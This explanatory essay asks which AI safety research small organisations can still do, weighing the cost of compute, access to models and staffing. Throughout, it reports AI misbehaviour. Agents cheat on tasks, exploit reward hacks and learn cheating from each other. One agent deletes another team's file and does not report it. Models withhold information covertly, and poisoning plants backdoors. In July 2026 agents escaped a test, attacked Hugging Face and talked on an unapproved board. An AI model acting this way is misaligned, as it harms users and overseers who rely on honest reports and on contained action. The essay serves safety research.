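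Research on emergent misalignment is the best evidence that small groups can keep up. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set. If each example had 500 tokens, one pass over the data at OpenAI's price of $25 per million tokens would have cost $75. The whole project cost far more because it needed many control experiments and months of work, but compute was not the main obstacle.

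Other researchers soon built on the finding. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, so it could be studied with little compute. OpenAI found features inside its own models that seemed to control the behaviour. A small group had discovered the problem, and a frontier lab then investigated it using access the group didn't have.

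Subliminal learning was also cheap to demonstrate. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect generally appeared only when the two models shared the same starting point. Labs often train models on other models' output, so the result matters in practice.

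The last two results needed more from a lab or a government. Apollo could design tests for covert behaviour, such as secretly withholding information, but only OpenAI could retrain its closed models to reduce it. After retraining, o3's rate of covert behaviour in these tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. For the poisoning study, researchers trained models from scratch and found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models of every size they tried. By a standard estimate, training the largest model once would take about 14,000 hours on a modern chip and cost about $42,000, which is nearly three months of an Anthropic fellow's allowance.

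The main expense in measuring METR's time horizons is paying people to work on timed tasks. A small nonprofit could afford about $150,000 of this work once, but would struggle to repeat it every year with much longer tasks.

### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, Gray Swan, the company behind the red-teaming contests, launched a public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the range across the 20 models tested:

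| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

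Gray Swan's record for GPT-6.2 Astra is dated November 17, so the company had results within about two weeks. The running costs were probably manageable too. Running 25 scenarios five times each on 20 models would take 2,500 runs, which would cost $25,000 at the $10 a run that the British institute reported for its cyber tests.

The results can distinguish a model that cheats in 4% of runs from one that cheats in half of them, but not models with similar rates. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan could narrow such intervals by running its scenarios more times, but writing new ones would probably help more, because 25 scenarios are a small sample of what agents do at work.

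Gray Swan has commercial ties to the developers whose models it tests. It says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the sponsors of its latest prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for reward hacking, which could look like favouritism, but Gemini 3.8 Flash came last even though Google is also a client. The newest Gemini models were also among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, so the results don't simply favour one customer.

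The tracker covers what anyone can observe in a released model. A smaller project by Dreadnode, another security company, shows that outsiders can also find problems in the tests behind labs' claims. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes running 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts, then auditing each of the 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Models solved only 26.1% of tasks honestly.

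Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench, a well-known cybersecurity test, without an audit for cheating. At $10 a run, Dreadnode's 1,518 runs would cost about $15,000. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 250 hours. Most small companies could supply both the money and the staff time, and without people to read the transcripts, the runs would have produced a score but no useful finding.

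### What works in small groups' favour

Open-weight models let outsiders study a model's internals and train it further without asking a lab's permission. Even a very small model can be enough for this kind of research, as the work on emergent misalignment showed. But open-weight models can behave quite differently from the best closed ones. In Gray Swan's test, all four open-weight models cheated in at least 16.6% of runs, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

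Cheap agents let a very small team run large experiments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a single-author paper, reports 17 experiments on six frontier models with a total of 20,111 agents. Even at a dollar per agent, the experiments would have cost about $20,000.

The experiments tested whether agents that share their work learn to cheat from each other. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before they saw anyone else's work. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. The paper appeared in late November, so it is too early to know whether labs will use it, but it gives them a reason to remove rejected cheats from shared records. A small group could test that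 fix.

Small organisations can also share software. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR released Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations, for anyone to use, and that at least one government unit uses it. A new group that uses Hawk can spend its first months writing tasks instead of building the system that runs them.

### What works against them

If the cost of testing the best available model keeps rising 3- to 18-fold a year, a set of runs that costs $25,000 today will cost $75,000 to $450,000 next year. Gray Swan could probably pay the lower figure, but many academic groups could not. Those groups could test older models for less, though the results would arrive after most users had switched to newer models.

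Releases also come in bunches. Gray Swan's tracker lists five models from Google and OpenAI dated November 10 to 18, 2026. METR usually takes one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so it would need five to ten weeks to measure all five one after another. More staff would let METR run several evaluations at once, but it would need enough people for the busiest fortnight of the year, and they would have less to do the rest of the time.

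METR now thinks misalignment should be assessed through periodic reviews of whole companies, not tests of each model at release. It carried out one such review at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The review concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A small team can do a review like this a few times a year, and it covers models that the public never sees, but the companies have to give the team access each time.

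Labs give pre-release access mainly to organisations they already trust. The New York Times reports that when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the British institute was the only non-American government organisation to receive it for safety testing, and that the institute released findings six days later. Money and staff helped it work that fast, but a private group with the same resources might not have received the model.

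Even the institute sees only part of what labs know. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained. The institute says that close collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both can be true if companies discuss their general methods but withhold the details. Those details would matter for judging whether training could have taught a model to hide its goals.

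### Who leaves, and who stays

Labs pay far more than outside organisations. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, or about $195,000, which is less than the bottom of METR's advertised range for researchers. The New York Times reports that many of the institute's employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some described the job as a government "tour of duty", which suggests that not all of them plan to stay.

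Fellowships train people for safety work but also help labs recruit them. Anthropic has said that about 80% of the fellows in its first cohort published papers and about 40% later joined the company full-time. Many of those who joined probably still work on safety, with better access and more compute than before, and the field as a whole may gain from that. But outside groups lose people who could have checked the lab's claims, and each departure is harder for a small team to absorb.

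People also move from AI companies to smaller organisations. METR's staff list includes the economist Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI in 2025, and senior staff at the British institute previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These cases show that people don't choose jobs on pay alone, but there seems to be no public count of moves in each direction, so the net loss to small organisations is unknown.

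Red teaming also has a shortage of skilled attackers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, because setting up attacks on agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The best performer on the original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's November contest drew 4,508 participants, more than twice as many as its large contest in spring 2025, but only 1,179 of them broke a model. Skilled attackers may be getting scarcer even as participation grows, and Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to develop more of them.

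### Which work can small groups still do?

In red teaming, small groups can keep up with released models. They can recruit through contests, reuse successful attacks and run automated attacks cheaply. They are weaker on the best-defended systems, where even the British institute's specialists need hours and custom software. They are also weaker on models without safeguards, which Gray Swan sometimes tests for labs in private contests under nondisclosure agreements.

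Evaluations differ in how much human work they need. A group of ten can write several dozen short tasks and run them on each new model, as Gray Swan does. Such a group can't easily time professionals on tasks that take weeks or run a laboratory trial with 600 novices. Those studies need a government, a large donor or several organisations that share the cost, and they will often finish after the models they tested are out of date.

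Small interpretability teams are in a good position as long as they work on open-weight models. Google DeepMind has already paid for the largest collections of sparse autoencoders that anyone can download. A well-funded nonprofit could even afford to repeat the first Gemma Scope, which used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. That much compute would cost about $130,000 on modern chips at $3 per chip-hour, not counting storage. But work on Gemma cannot confirm that a finding holds for Claude, so it is harder for outsiders to keep up with labs' models than for labs to keep up with outside research.

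Good ideas matter most in alignment research, as emergent misalignment and subliminal learning show. Small groups are less able to prove that a fix works at full scale. Anthropic's automated researchers found a method that was nearly perfect on small models but gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, and an outside group could not have run the Sonnet 4 test. Labs could make small groups' alignment research much more useful by testing the groups' most promising methods on production models and publishing the results.

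Small organisations outside the labs mostly can't enforce usage policies, because they can't see the traffic or close accounts. They can still build open-weight classifiers for companies that have none, and test whether a lab's filters block what its rules forbid. Hiring more people wouldn't let them measure how many users a lab wrongly bans, because that requires the lab's records.

Outsiders can investigate some serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. OpenAI confirmed its involvement on July 21, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent assessment dated August 26 (listed in Wilson 2026, *What I learned from cheating clankers*). Vaid's experiments suggest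 how cheating could spread through such a group, but only the original messages can show whether it did.
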